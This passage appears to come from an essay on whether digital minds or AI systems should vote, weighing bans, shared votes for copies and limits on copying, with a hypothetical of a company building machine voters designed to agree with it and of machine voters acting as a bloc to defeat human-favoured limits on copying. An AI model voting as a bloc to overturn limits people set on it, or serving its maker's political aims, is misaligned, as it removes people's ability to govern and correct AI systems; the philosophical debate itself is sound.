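The most serious objection to a ban is that most of the population would live under laws it had no part in making. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates this with Emma, an imagined AI whose mind resembles an adult human's. She has to obey society's rules but can't vote, own property or make contracts. Her maker also stops her from developing political opinions, in case they annoy customers. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that such minds might be morally entitled to democratic representation, which current institutions can't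 provide.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring people over equal digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Apartheid South Africa is an obvious comparison, since a minority denied the majority a vote in national elections, but black South Africans were not copies of one mind or created to win an election. If a company built 128 million machine voters designed to agree with it, giving them full votes would leave 100 million people unable to affect any result. Denying the machines votes would also take political power from a very large group.

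Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could be a person without being able to feel anything. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they say it would need a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life. They don't think today's systems have either in the required sense. If later systems had both, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would give them equal standing but not automatically the same rights as people, because their needs and way of existing would be so different. This would allow special voting rules for machines without treating them as inferior, but it doesn't settle which rules would be fair.

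Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with people who could clone themselves helps test whether a voting rule is fair to machines. Making copies share one vote passes the test, because the same rule would apply to a person who made copies. A permanent ban on all machine voters fails, at least for minds that are equal to ours and that nobody controls, because it excludes them for being machines. Sharing a vote is still hard on a copy that never asked to exist. Limits on copying are easier to defend, because they don't deny a vote to any mind that already exists.

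Banning machines from voting might also be dangerous for people. Elections help keep the peace partly because they show each side how much support the other has, so the losers can see that a fight would probably go badly. If machines did most of the work and policing but couldn't vote, an election would no longer show who was stronger. People would win every time, but their government would rely on machines to carry out its orders.

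Whatever rule a country prefers, it would be much easier to adopt before there are many machine voters. In the electorate model, if people favor limits on copying by 52 to 48, machines voting as a bloc could defeat the limits by year 3.
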